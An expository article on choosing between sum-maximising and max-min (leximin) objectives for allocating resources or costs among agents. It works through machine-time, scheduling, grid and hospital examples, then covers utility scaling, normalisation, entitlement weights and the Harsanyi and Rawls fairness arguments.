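# Maximising the minimum or the sum: choosing an objective for decisions that affect many agents

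## The two objectives and a first example

Economists, engineers and computer scientists often treat a decision that affects several parties as an optimisation problem, in which they identify the possible outcomes, score each one and choose the one with the best score. The score has to combine the parties' interests into one number, and two ways of doing this are common. The sum objective selects the outcome with the largest total welfare, while the max-min objective selects the outcome in which the worst-off party does best. Sometimes both objectives select the same outcome. When they do not, the choice of objective determines what each party gets.

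### Definitions

An *agent* is any party whose welfare or cost the decision affects: a person, a group, a robot or a program. A *utility* is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent. An *allocation* is a division of resources, items or tasks among the agents. Budgets run out and an indivisible item can go to only one agent, so some allocations are impossible; those that remain make up the *feasible set*, S. With n agents, and uᵢ(x) for the utility of agent i under allocation x, the two objectives are:

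- Sum: maximise u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) over all x in S.
- Max-min: maximise min{u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)} over all x in S.

In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) write the general form of both problems as maximising W(u) over the feasible set. W is a social welfare function, which is any rule that turns a list of utilities, u, into a single score. A designer can therefore change W without changing the rest of the problem.

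The sum objective is also called utilitarian, and max-min is also called maximin, egalitarian or Rawlsian. When the number of agents is fixed, maximising the sum is the same as maximising the average. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) also express the sum objective as a pairwise comparison, in which a change is acceptable if the gainers gain at least as much in total as the losers lose. Under max-min, gains and losses matter only if they change the lowest utility.

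### An hour of machine time

Three agents must divide one hour of time on a machine. Agent 1 gains 6 units of utility per hour of use, agent 2 gains 3 and agent 3 gains 1. If xᵢ is agent i's share of the hour, the utilities are 6x₁, 3x₂ and x₃. The feasible set consists of all splits with non-negative shares that add up to at most 1.

Moving a minute from agent 2 to agent 1 lowers agent 2's utility by 3/60 and raises agent 1's by 6/60, however many minutes have already moved. The sum is therefore largest when agent 1 has all the minutes, which gives utilities of (6, 0, 0) and a total of 6.

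Under max-min, all three agents have the same utility, u, at the optimum. If their utilities were unequal, taking a little time from a better-off agent and dividing it among the worst-off would raise the minimum. To reach u, agent 1 needs u/6 of an hour, agent 2 needs u/3 and agent 3 needs u. These shares must add up to the whole hour, so u/6 + u/3 + u = 1. This gives u = 2/3, with shares of 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3 and a total utility of 2.

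| Rule | Minutes for agents 1, 2, 3 | Utilities | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Equal time | 20, 20, 20 | 2, 1, 1/3 | 3⅓ | 1/3 |
| Max-min | 6⅔, 13⅓, 40 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |

Max-min gives most of the resource to agent 3, the least productive agent, which receives 40 minutes, six times as much as agent 1. The middle row shows an equal split, which people often confuse with max-min. Equal time gives agent 3 half the utility it would get under max-min, because it needs more time than the others to reach the same utility.

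Chen and Hooker give the general form of the max-min solution: with a budget B and utilities aᵢxᵢ, every agent's utility is B divided by the sum of the terms 1/aᵢ. An agent with a very small aᵢ therefore receives almost the whole budget. If agent 3 gained only 0.1 units per hour, it would receive about 57 of the 60 minutes under max-min, and all three agents would have a utility of roughly 0.095. The sum solution would not change.

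The sum objective gives the whole hour to one agent here partly because the rates are constant. If each agent's first minutes were worth more than its later ones, say with utilities of 6√x₁, 3√x₂ and √x₃, the sum objective would split the hour into about 47, 12 and 1 minutes.

### Pareto efficiency and leximin

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. Most people would accept this as a minimum requirement, but it is a weak one. In the machine example, every split that uses the full hour is Pareto efficient, including all three in the table.

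An allocation that maximises the sum is always Pareto efficient, because making one agent better off without making another worse off would raise the total. An allocation that maximises the minimum may not be. Suppose that agent 3 can use the machine for at most 15 minutes, which caps its utility at 1/4. No allocation can then have a minimum above 1/4. Agents 1 and 2 need only 2½ and 5 minutes to reach that level, so 37½ minutes are left over, and the max-min objective has the same value whether or not anyone uses them.

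*Leximin* removes this gap. It maximises the lowest utility first, then the second lowest, and so on up the list. In the capped example agent 3 keeps its 15 minutes, agent 1 gets 15 and agent 2 gets 30, for utilities of (1.5, 1.5, 0.25) and no idle time. A leximin optimum is always Pareto efficient, as Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, point out. (Computing one can take a sequence of optimisations instead of a single one.)

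Ties are worse when there are few items to go round. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, give an example with three agents and two indivisible resources. At least one agent always gets nothing, so the minimum is always 0 and max-min ranks all allocations equally. The sum is highest when agent 2, who values the pair at 17, gets both resources, for utilities of (0, 17, 0). The best allocation under leximin gives the first resource to agent 1 and the second to agent 3, leaving agent 2 with nothing. The utilities are then (5, 0, 6), and the total falls from 17 to 11.

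Max-min and leximin never rank a change as an improvement if it lowers one person's utility and benefits nobody, so neither is a rule for equality as such. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that a more extreme egalitarian might make such a change just to narrow the gap. In the first version of the machine example, the utilities are equal only because time can be transferred freely between agents, and they are unequal in the capped version.

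### The same objectives for costs

Many problems involve distributing burdens, such as waiting time, workload or travel distance. If cᵢ(x) is agent i's cost, the sum objective becomes minimising the total cost, and the max-min objective becomes minimising the largest cost, which is called *min-max*. These are mathematically equivalent to the original objectives, with each agent's utility defined as the negative of its cost.

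Machine scheduling, the branch of operational research that assigns jobs to machines over time, has its own names for the two objectives. In *Deterministic Machine Scheduling Problems*, Lawler, Lenstra and colleagues divide the field's objectives into "minsum" and "minmax" problems. If each job is measured by its completion time, the minsum version minimises total completion time, and the minmax version minimises the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes.

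Suppose three jobs need 1, 3 and 6 minutes on a single machine. If the shortest runs first, they finish at minutes 1, 4 and 10, which add up to 15. If the longest runs first, they finish at minutes 6, 9 and 10, which add up to 25. The makespan, the time when the last job finishes, is 10 minutes in any order that keeps the machine busy, so here only the sum objective distinguishes good schedules from bad ones.

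With the same jobs on two identical machines, we can instead treat the machines as the agents and try to minimise the minutes each one works. The total is 10 minutes for every schedule, so the sum objective can't distinguish between schedules, whereas min-max selects the one that puts the 6-minute job on one machine and the remaining two jobs on the other. This reverses the earlier result, so which objective is useful here depends on whether the agents are the jobs or the machines.

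The two objectives can also be combined. Radunović and Le Boudec describe a client that needs data at a total rate of at least 7 from two servers, the second of which sits behind a link that carries only 3. Every split that adds up to exactly 7 minimises the total load. Min-max then selects 4 from the first server and 3 from the second, which is as close to an even split as the link allows.

### Where the two objectives came from

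Maximising the sum is the older of the two objectives. D'Aspremont and Gevers trace its popularity to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and call it perhaps the most popular formula for social evaluation since then. They cite two later sources for the focus on the worst-off, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1966 and the philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls's own principle was narrower than the formula that now carries his name. He applied it to the design of social institutions and to "primary goods", the things any rational person would want. He defended it by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. It was also one of two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists the first as a guarantee of equal basic rights and liberties.

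Economists restated the idea in terms of utility. In *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Gilardone (2011) traces this change through the work of the economist Amartya Sen. In 1974 Sen compared the utilitarian rule, the maximin rule and its lexicographic refinement on the problem of dividing a cake among n people. A 1976 paper introduced the short name "leximin" for the refinement. According to Gilardone, Sen did not acknowledge until 1979, in a footnote, that Rawls's principle concerned primary goods and not utility. Max-min utility is still called "Rawlsian", but Rawls's argument about institutions does not necessarily support a rule for sharing machine time.

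Scheduling researchers arrived at both objectives in the 1950s for different reasons. Potts and Strusevich, in *Fifty Years of Scheduling*, credit a 1954 paper by Johnson with starting the field. Johnson minimised the makespan, which is the time when the last job finishes, for jobs that pass through two machines in turn. In 1956 Smith showed that running the shortest job first minimises the sum of completion times on one machine. Johnson's min-max objective needs no appeal to fairness, since the makespan is how long the whole batch takes.

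Network engineers did have fairness in mind when they looked for a way to share link capacity among data flows. They called an allocation *max-min fair* if no flow can go faster without slowing another that is already no faster than it. This is stricter than the max-min objective. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, two flows have their own links, of capacity 7 and 3, and then share a link of capacity 8. Rates of (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3) all achieve the highest possible minimum, but only (5, 3) is max-min fair. When a max-min fair allocation exists, it is the unique leximin optimum, so "max-min" in a networking paper often means what an economist calls leximin. The rates (5, 3) also fill the shared link, so in this case the max-min fair allocation also maximises the sum.

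Research on multi-agent systems, in which autonomous programs negotiate or cooperate, leaned heavily towards the sum. In 2003, Endriss and Maudet observed in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* that only Pareto efficiency and the utilitarian view were widely used in the field. In 2006, Endriss and colleagues wrote that the field usually took the utilitarian reading of social welfare "for granted", whereas welfare economists had long compared several readings. Their examples show why no single default suits every application. When owners have jointly paid for an earth observation satellite, each expects a fair share of its time, so an egalitarian objective seems apt. In an online market where the programs have no obligations to each other, the sum is a reasonable measure of overall profit.

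They call the choice, for software agents, a "technical design decision" and contrast it with the ethical debates of the social sciences. This is only partly convincing, because a program may have no interests of its own but usually acts for someone who does. Endriss and Maudet had themselves remarked that owners would want to know a system's principles before sending an agent into it.

### What a designer has to decide

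Writing down one of the two formulas is the quick part. A designer also has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Whose welfare counts, and on what scale to measure it. Agent 3's 40 minutes depend entirely on the claim that its hour is worth 1 when agent 1's is worth 6.
2. Which of the fairness arguments for each objective apply to the case at hand.
3. How to find the best allocation, which is one kind of problem for divisible resources such as machine time and another for items that nobody can split.
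4. Whether to use a lottery when every fixed outcome is unfair to someone.
5. How to apply the objective to routes, task assignments and policies that a system learns from experience.
6. How much total utility the fairer objective gives up, and whether a compromise rule would be better.
7. Whether the result holds up when the utility estimates are noisy or the agents misreport them.

A developer who trains a single language model for people who disagree about how it should answer faces all of these questions at once.

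## Deciding whose welfare counts and on what scale

If the owners of the three agents in the machine example each chose their own utility scale independently, neither the max-min split nor the sum-maximising split is justified. But the two objectives depend on different features of the numbers, so a scale can be good enough for one and useless for the other.

### What each objective compares

Under the sum objective, a designer deciding whether to move a minute from agent 2 to agent 1 has to compare gains and losses. The designer needs to know whether agent 1 gains more than agent 2 loses, but not how well off either of them is. Max-min requires comparing levels instead, so the designer has to know which agent is worse off, but not by how much. *Nash welfare*, the product of the agents' utilities, is a common compromise between the two. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling one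 agent's utility makes up for halving another's. Each agent's utility can therefore be measured in its own unit, provided that its zero point isn't arbitrary.

Economists state these requirements as *invariance conditions*. Each condition names a change of scale and requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same after it. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such conditions as ways of making certain information "inadmissible". If moving an agent's zero can never alter the ranking, for example, the position of that zero cannot count. The three rankings stay the same when a designer replaces every uᵢ as follows:

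- Sum: by αᵢ + βuᵢ, with β > 0. Each agent can have its own zero, αᵢ, but all agents share the unit, β.
- Max-min and leximin: by φ(uᵢ), where φ is any strictly increasing function, the same for all agents.
- Nash welfare: by βᵢuᵢ, with βᵢ > 0. Each agent can have its own unit, but the zeros stay where they are and all utilities must be positive.

The first two conditions are from *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), and the third is from *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002). The table shows the machine example under several changes of scale, where the utilities start as 6x₁, 3x₂ and x₃. Each entry gives the minutes for agents 1, 2 and 3.

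| Change to the utilities | Sum | Max-min | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 0, 0 | 6⅔, 13⅓, 40 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Add 1 to agent 3's utility | 60, 0, 0 | 13⅓, 26⅔, 20 | 30, 30, 0 |
| Multiply agent 3's utility by 10 | 0, 0, 60 | 16⅔, 33⅓, 10 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Take the square root of every utility | 36, 18, 6 | 6⅔, 13⅓, 40 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Rescale every utility to a maximum of 1 | any full split | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

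Adding 1 to agent 3's utility moves only its zero point. The allocation that maximises the sum stays the same, but agent 3 loses half its time under max-min and all of it under Nash welfare. Multiplying that utility by 10 changes its unit, which raises agent 3's time from nothing to the whole hour under the sum but cuts it from 40 minutes to 10 under max-min.

Taking the square root of every utility preserves their order, within and between agents, so the max-min shares stay the same. The shares that maximise the sum change from (1, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because first minutes are now worth more than later ones. (The earlier square-root variant gave a more lopsided split because it took the root of the time only.) A designer who knows only which agents are better off than which others has no reason to prefer either scale, and so no reason to prefer either of these sum-maximising solutions.

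D'Aspremont and Gevers also proved results in the other direction, using three conditions: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two outcomes, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and the agents' names do not matter. The sum is the only rule that satisfies these three conditions and its own invariance condition. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies the three conditions, its own invariance condition and two mild extra requirements, which the sum also meets. The two rules therefore differ only in the information about utility that they use.

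D'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument for choosing max-min whenever information is scarce, which is that ranking welfare levels looks easier than finding a common unit. They called this advantage illusory once a planner compares people at all. They seem right about waiting times in minutes, which give both levels and differences. Their view is less convincing for survey answers such as "satisfied" and "very satisfied", which put people in order but don't show how far apart they are.

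### Where comparable numbers come from

Refusing to compare agents at all does not solve the problem. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out the classic result. A rule must be a dictatorship, in which a single agent's utility decides everything, if it is continuous, prefers any outcome that is better for everyone, and gives the same ranking whatever unit and zero each agent uses. With only two outcomes to rank, each agent has two numbers, and a suitable unit and zero can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only who prefers which outcome, and Arrow had already shown that preference orders alone do not provide enough information for a satisfactory rule.

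Nash welfare avoids this result by fixing the zero point of each agent's utility. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark outcome that is at least as bad for every agent as any other, and multiplies the agents' improvements over it. Choosing the benchmark is still a judgement about all the agents, and it can change which decision is best. Moulin gives the example of placing a facility on a street of length 1, where everyone wants to live close to it. One resident lives at the end of the street (position 0) and another in the middle (position ½). If zero utility means being a distance of 1 from the facility, Nash welfare is highest with the facility at ¼. If it means the facility is as far from that resident as the street allows, the best position is ½.

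Whether utilities are comparable depends largely on what they measure. Moulin treats the distance from a person's home to a facility as an objective fact, and the amount of a vitamin a person needs as nearly one, but sees no common scale for how much people enjoy a piece of cake. Shilov and colleagues list practical obstacles: a farm's yield may depend on water in ways nobody can estimate well, the value of an hour's travel time differs between people, and customers who report their own electricity needs may exaggerate them.

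One way to get a common unit is to express everyone's utility in terms of the same thing, just as prices express the value of different goods in money. Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise this idea in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, defining utilities as comparable exactly when they share such a unit. Choosing the unit fixes each utility up to an additive constant. That is enough for maximising the sum, but maximising the minimum also requires knowing where each agent's zero lies.

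The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) that economists have inferred too much from invariance. For example, a rule that gives extra priority to people whose welfare is below 50 ranks (45, 45) above (60, 30), but if everyone's welfare doubles, it ranks (90, 90) and (120, 60) equally. The standard theory would reject this rule because multiplying all the numbers by 2 changes its ranking. Nebel replies that doubling people's welfare is a real change, whereas switching to a unit half the size changes only the numbers, including the threshold, which becomes 100. This is a reasonable defence of thresholds, but it means that a designer who writes a threshold into an objective has to record its unit and convert the threshold whenever the scale changes.

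### Normalising each agent's utilities

A common shortcut is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Economists call the sum of these scores *relative utilitarianism*. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives two practical reasons for normalising: agents can no longer gain by scaling their reported utilities up or down, and algorithms are unlikely to be able to guarantee a good approximation to the largest total when utilities are unbounded.

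In the machine example, normalising turns the utilities into x₁, x₂ and x₃. Max-min then gives equal shares, and the sum no longer distinguishes between full allocations, because they all add up to 1. Normalising loses real information about productivity if agent 1's figure of 6 was a count of jobs finished per hour, but nothing of value if it was a score that the agent's owner made up.

Normalised scores also depend on which outcomes are on the list. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and three outcomes. The agents' costs are (2, 4) for outcome x, (4, 2) for y and (3, 3) for z. Each agent's costs span a range of 2, and dividing by that range gives x and y the same total, 3. If the costs for z are (1, 8) instead, the ranges become 3 and 6, and the totals become 4/3 for x and 5/3 for y. The lower total now favours x over y, although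 the costs for x and y have not changed.

D'Aspremont and Gevers's later survey reports a similar objection from Arrow about adding an outcome that everyone considers the worst. They think the objection loses its force if the scale already includes the worst outcome imaginable. A designer who normalises should therefore fix both ends of each agent's scale before listing the options.

### Individuals or groups

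Suppose groups A and B have two members each. Policy P gives the members of A utilities of 1 and 9, and both members of B a utility of 4. Policy Q gives the members of A 3 and 5, and both members of B 3.9. If the groups are the agents and their utilities are averages, the minimum is 4 under P and 3.9 under Q, so max-min selects P. A's average of 5 under P doesn't show that one member gets only 1. If the individuals are the agents, the minimum is 1 under P and 3 under Q, so max-min selects Q.

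There are good reasons to use groups. Often the only data are about groups, and a minimum over thousands of individuals can depend on one badly measured person. Some benefits, such as a village well, also reach a whole group at once. The choice between individuals and groups also comes up with annotators, the people who rate a language model's answers. Signs of a bad grouping include the lowest individual utility falling while the lowest group average rises, and the decision changing when the groups are drawn differently, say by age instead of by region.

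Counting individuals instead of groups does not always give larger groups more weight. In one of Moulin's examples, people share a radio with five stations, and each person likes only one. If the agents are individuals, maximising the sum means playing the most popular station all the time. Maximising the minimum means playing each station a fifth of the time, even if one has 60 fans and another has 1. If each set of fans counted as a single agent, the max-min answer would not change, and the sum of group averages would be the same however the time was shared.

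### Levels, gains or shares of the best attainable outcome

A hospital can treat only one of two patients. Patient A will live for 2 years without treatment and 3 with it, and patient B will live for 10 years without treatment and 20 with it. If utility is the number of years each patient lives, max-min favours treating A, which raises the minimum from 2 to 3. If utility is the number of years gained, the minimum is 0 whichever patient is treated, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of B, who would gain 10 years compared with 1 for A. The sum is higher on both measures if B is treated, because switching from years lived to years gained lowers both totals by 12. The choice between levels and gains matters for max-min and Nash welfare but not for the sum.

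Comparing welfare levels is appropriate when the decision is meant to make up for a bad starting point, as with basic needs. Comparing gains fits better when agents have a claim to what they already have, as with firms that could each leave a joint project and must do better by staying. *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2008) takes the second approach and measures each person's improvement over having no resources. Its fairness index therefore doesn't depend on where each person's welfare scale has its zero, though it still requires a common unit. Using gains where levels are appropriate produces allocations that look even but leave the poorest agents as far behind as before. Misusing levels typically means spending almost everything on small improvements for whoever started lowest.

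Whichever baseline a designer picks, it should not move when the list of options changes. Nebel gives an example in which Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and the rule is to maximise the sum of the square roots of their welfare. One option gives each of them 1 unit and the other gives Bob 3. If zero is set at the worst level on offer, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the rule favours helping both. Adding a pointless third option that makes each of them 100 units worse off lowers the zero by 100. The first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule favours helping only Bob.

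A third measure is each agent's gain as a share of the largest gain it could attain. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* solution, a rule from bargaining theory, is based on maximising the smallest share. It needs no common unit, because each agent's gain is compared only with its own maximum. In the machine example, the rule splits the time equally and gives every agent a third of its maximum. Chen and Hooker warn that the rule tends to favour agents with greater opportunity. Agent 1 gets six times agent 3's utility because its maximum is six times as large.

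Hall and colleagues discuss an application in which this choice is hard to avoid. When a local grid cannot take all the solar power that households produce, the operator has to turn some away. Suppose three households can produce 10, 5 and 2 kilowatts and the grid can take 11, so 6 must be turned away. Minimising the largest loss in kilowatts takes 2 kilowatts from each household, which is a fifth of the first household's output and all of the third's. Minimising the largest percentage loss takes about 35% of each household's output. The first rule treats access to the grid as something to share equally, while the second protects each household's investment in proportion to its size.

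### An agent who cannot be helped

If the machine example had a fourth agent that never used the machine and had a utility of 0.1 whatever happened, the minimum couldn't rise above 0.1. Max-min would then rank equally every split that gives the others at least 0.1. Moulin gives an example where this happens without an unusual agent. A town must place a waste facility somewhere on a fully inhabited street, and each resident's utility is their distance from it. Someone always lives next door, so the minimum is 0 wherever the facility goes.

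Under the sum and leximin, an agent with the same utility in every outcome has no effect on the ranking, so a designer can draw up a generous list of agents without much risk. Max-min lacks this property, as Blackorby and Bossert note, so its results depend on exactly who is on the list.

Measuring gains does not solve the problem, because the fourth agent's gain is always 0, so the minimum cannot rise above 0. Dividing that agent's gain by its best attainable gain gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined and so at least reveals the problem. The designer has to either leave such agents out of the minimum or use leximin.

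An agent whom the decision can help only slightly is harder to handle, because leximin still puts it first. When agent 3 gained only 0.1 units per hour, it received about 57 of the 60 minutes. Measuring each agent's outcome as a share of the best it could attain would reduce that to 20. But if the low rate of gain reflects a serious disability, and the resource is care instead of machine time, many people would say that fairness requires the larger share. A designer can detect these cases by solving the problem again without the worst-off agent and seeing how much everyone else gains.

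### One period or the whole span

Suppose an hour on the machine is worth 6 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2 on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. Applying max-min to each day separately gives the less productive agent six-sevenths of the hour both times, and each agent finishes with about 1.7 units. Applying it to the two days together gives agent 1 all of Monday and agent 2 all of Tuesday, for 6 units each. Maximising the sum gives this second result whether the days are treated separately or together, as long as one day's decision does not restrict the next.

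A longer span makes it easier for agents' turns to balance out, which Hall and colleagues see as a major opportunity for automated systems that allocate the same resource repeatedly. The literature that Nebel reviews uses a whole lifetime as the span, with one number for each person. The case for a short span is strongest when a need can't wait, as with food or medicine, or when agents may leave before their turn comes. One sign that the span is too long is that an agent has a respectable total but goes a long time with nothing. When the span is too short, everyone gets a small share in every period and nobody does well.

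The designer also has to decide whether past losses count. Shilov and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that could prioritise vehicles already delayed. A min-max rule on total delay would do this, while one based only on delay at the next junction would treat a vehicle that is an hour late like any other. They regard this as a deliberate choice about fairness that better measurement would not settle.

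### Equal or unequal entitlements

As defined so far, both objectives treat agents alike if their utilities are alike. Hall and colleagues point out that this may not be appropriate when agents have priority levels set in advance. Owners who paid different amounts for a machine might also reasonably object. The usual remedy is to give each agent a weight, wᵢ. The sum objective then maximises the total of wᵢuᵢ, and max-min maximises the smallest value of uᵢ/wᵢ.

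Suppose agent 1 paid for half the machine and the other two paid for a quarter each, so that the weights are 2, 1 and 1. Weighted max-min gives utilities of (1.2, 0.6, 0.6), which takes 12, 12 and 36 minutes. Agent 1 has twice the utility of the others but only a fifth of the time, which is probably not what it expected when it paid for half the machine. If payment entitles the agents to time, the designer should apply the weights to shares of the hour, which gives them 30, 15 and 15 minutes. The weighted sum still gives agent 1 the whole hour, and would do so even if agent 3 had five times agent 1's weight.

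Weights are easy to apply the wrong way round. Under max-min, multiplying agent 1's utility by 2 makes it look better off, which cuts its time from 6⅔ minutes to about 3½. A weight is also mathematically identical to a change of unit, so an arbitrary choice of scale can give one agent priority that nobody chose to give it.

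## The fairness arguments for each objective

Once a designer has settled the list of agents and measured their utilities on a common scale, they can use either objective and need a reason to prefer one. The best-known arguments for each start from the same thought experiment, in which someone chooses an arrangement without knowing which agent they will be. The economist John Harsanyi concluded in 1953 that a rational person would choose the highest average utility. Rawls used a similar device to argue for prioritising the worst-off.

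### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, distinguishes moral judgements from personal preferences. In his example, a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing only a personal preference. It would be a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society. Taking someone's place includes taking on their tastes, so someone judging a fish-heavy dormitory menu has to consider how much the students like fish.

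Harsanyi assumes that a rational person maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. When the chance of occupying each place is 1/n, expected utility equals the average utility of the members. In the machine example, the observer has a one-third chance of being each agent. If agent 1 gets the whole hour, the observer has a one-third chance of a utility of 6 and a two-thirds chance of 0, so the expected utility is 2. Equal time gives an expected utility of about 1.1, and max-min gives a utility of 2/3 for certain.

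Many people would hesitate to accept a two-thirds chance of nothing. Harsanyi answers that the utilities should already reflect this caution. He uses *von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, numbers chosen so that a person's preferences between gambles match the gambles' expected utilities. If someone pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, then $1,000 must be worth at least 1,000 times as much to them as $5. Likewise, an observer who refuses the gamble on the machine shows that 6 was too high a number for a whole hour. This reply is consistent, but it rules out numbers that don't reflect attitudes to risk, such as a count of jobs finished per hour.

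### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, needs no imaginary observer. It concerns *lotteries*, meaning any options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
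2. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is a Pareto condition, called *ex ante* because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Together, the premises imply that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

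By the third premise, two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, p and q, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values for p and q. By the second premise, the same is true of the overall value. The same reasoning applies to a coin with any other odds. A function that preserves averages in this way has a constant slope in each individual's utility, so it has the form w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, plus a constant. The second half of the third premise allows all the weights to be positive.

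The theorem does not make the weights equal. Changing an agent's weight is equivalent to changing the unit of that agent's utility, so a designer still needs another way to put the utilities in a common unit. The impartial observer argument fills this gap by giving the observer the same probability of being in each agent's place.

An example with two agents shows why max-min is incompatible with the premises. Outcome A gives them utilities of (5, 5), B gives (11, 0) and C gives (0, 11). Max-min ranks A above both B and C. A fair coin toss between B and C gives each agent an expected utility of 5.5, so the third premise makes the toss better than A. But the second premise implies that a lottery between two outcomes both worse than A cannot be better than A.

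Anyone who ranks these outcomes by their minimum must therefore reject one of the two premises, and there are arguments against each. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto condition. In the example, everyone knows before the toss that one agent will end up with nothing, even though the toss is a good bet for each agent. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise, arguing that a fair toss may be better than either of its results.

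### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if one accepts all three premises. They argued that Harsanyi gave no reason to think the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities in his theorem are the same as welfare, which is what utilitarianism is about.

Suppose welfare has its own scale, and everyone is cautious enough that their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people welfare levels of (36, 36) and another gives them (100, 1). Total welfare is 72 in the first and 101 in the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second. Harsanyi's theorem instead adds up the von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are (6, 6) and (10, 1). Their totals are 12 and 11, which favours the first outcome. On this view, the theorem can support a rule that gives extra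 weight to people with low welfare.

Greaves says that most of the literature sides with Sen and Weymark, but she defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise numerical scale. People could say that one life went better than another, but the usual meaning of the word did not settle whether the gap between two lives was twice as large as some other gap. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this. If Greaves is right, he had no independent quantity to confuse with utility, and the dispute is largely about the meaning of "well-being".

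Her defence works well when the utilities have no other source, as with an overall judgement of how good someone's life is. It is less helpful to a designer whose numbers already have a unit, such as years of life or litres of water. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the utilities that people's choices reveal, not adding up litres.

### Rawls's original position

Rawls called his version of the thought experiment the *original position*, and the missing knowledge a *veil of ignorance*. It differs from Harsanyi's in two ways. The people in it have no probabilities to work with, and they are making a binding agreement about the basic institutions of their society. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, gives three conditions under which it makes sense to compare options by their worst outcomes:

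- The parties have no reliable way to estimate how likely the various outcomes are.
- The option with the best worst outcome guarantees a level that is already quite satisfactory, so gains above it matter relatively little.
- The worst outcomes of the other options are far below this level, and perhaps intolerable.

Suppose one constitution guarantees everyone at least 50 on some scale, and another would give most people 70 but might leave some with 2. If 50 is enough for a good life and 2 means persecution, few people would gamble on the second constitution. If 50 is barely enough to live on, or the worst outcome under the second is 48, the argument is much weaker. Rawls did not require all three conditions to hold completely. He thought that if the third holds completely, the guaranteed level need only be reasonably satisfactory and the probabilities at least partly unknown.

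He applied this reasoning to a choice between his own two principles of justice and the principle of maximising average utility. He argued that maximising average utility could justify restricting the religious freedom of a small minority if the majority gained enough from it. The parties could not risk this, because they would not know whether they belonged to the minority. He added that an agreement has to be made in good faith. Unlike a gambler, who can try to recover from a loss, someone who has promised to live by a principle has to accept its results for life. The parties should therefore reject any principle they might find impossible to honour.

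This argument supports max-min much less than its reputation suggests. Rawls himself thought it strongly supports equal basic liberties but gives little support to the *difference principle*, his rule that inequalities in income and wealth must benefit the least advantaged. He made the same separation in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), where he calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

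### The reciprocity argument

Rawls's case for the difference principle rests on *reciprocity*, the idea that people who gain more from cooperation should do so on terms that those who gain less can accept. The table shows the income and wealth of two groups of equal size in a made-up example. The arrangements differ only in how much they pay the more advantaged group. Higher pay for that group encourages training and effort, which increases output.

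| Arrangement | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| D | 45 | 16 | 61 |
| E | 60 | 8 | 68 |

The difference principle selects C, maximising the sum selects E, and maximising the sum subject to a floor of 12 selects D. Rawls starts from equal division at A and notes that both groups gain from moving to B and then to C. After C, the more advantaged can gain only if the others lose, so he stops there.

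Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses why Rawls measured gains from equal division instead of from people's actual holdings. In an unjust society, past injustice gives some people more bargaining power than others, and gains measured from actual holdings would reflect that injustice.

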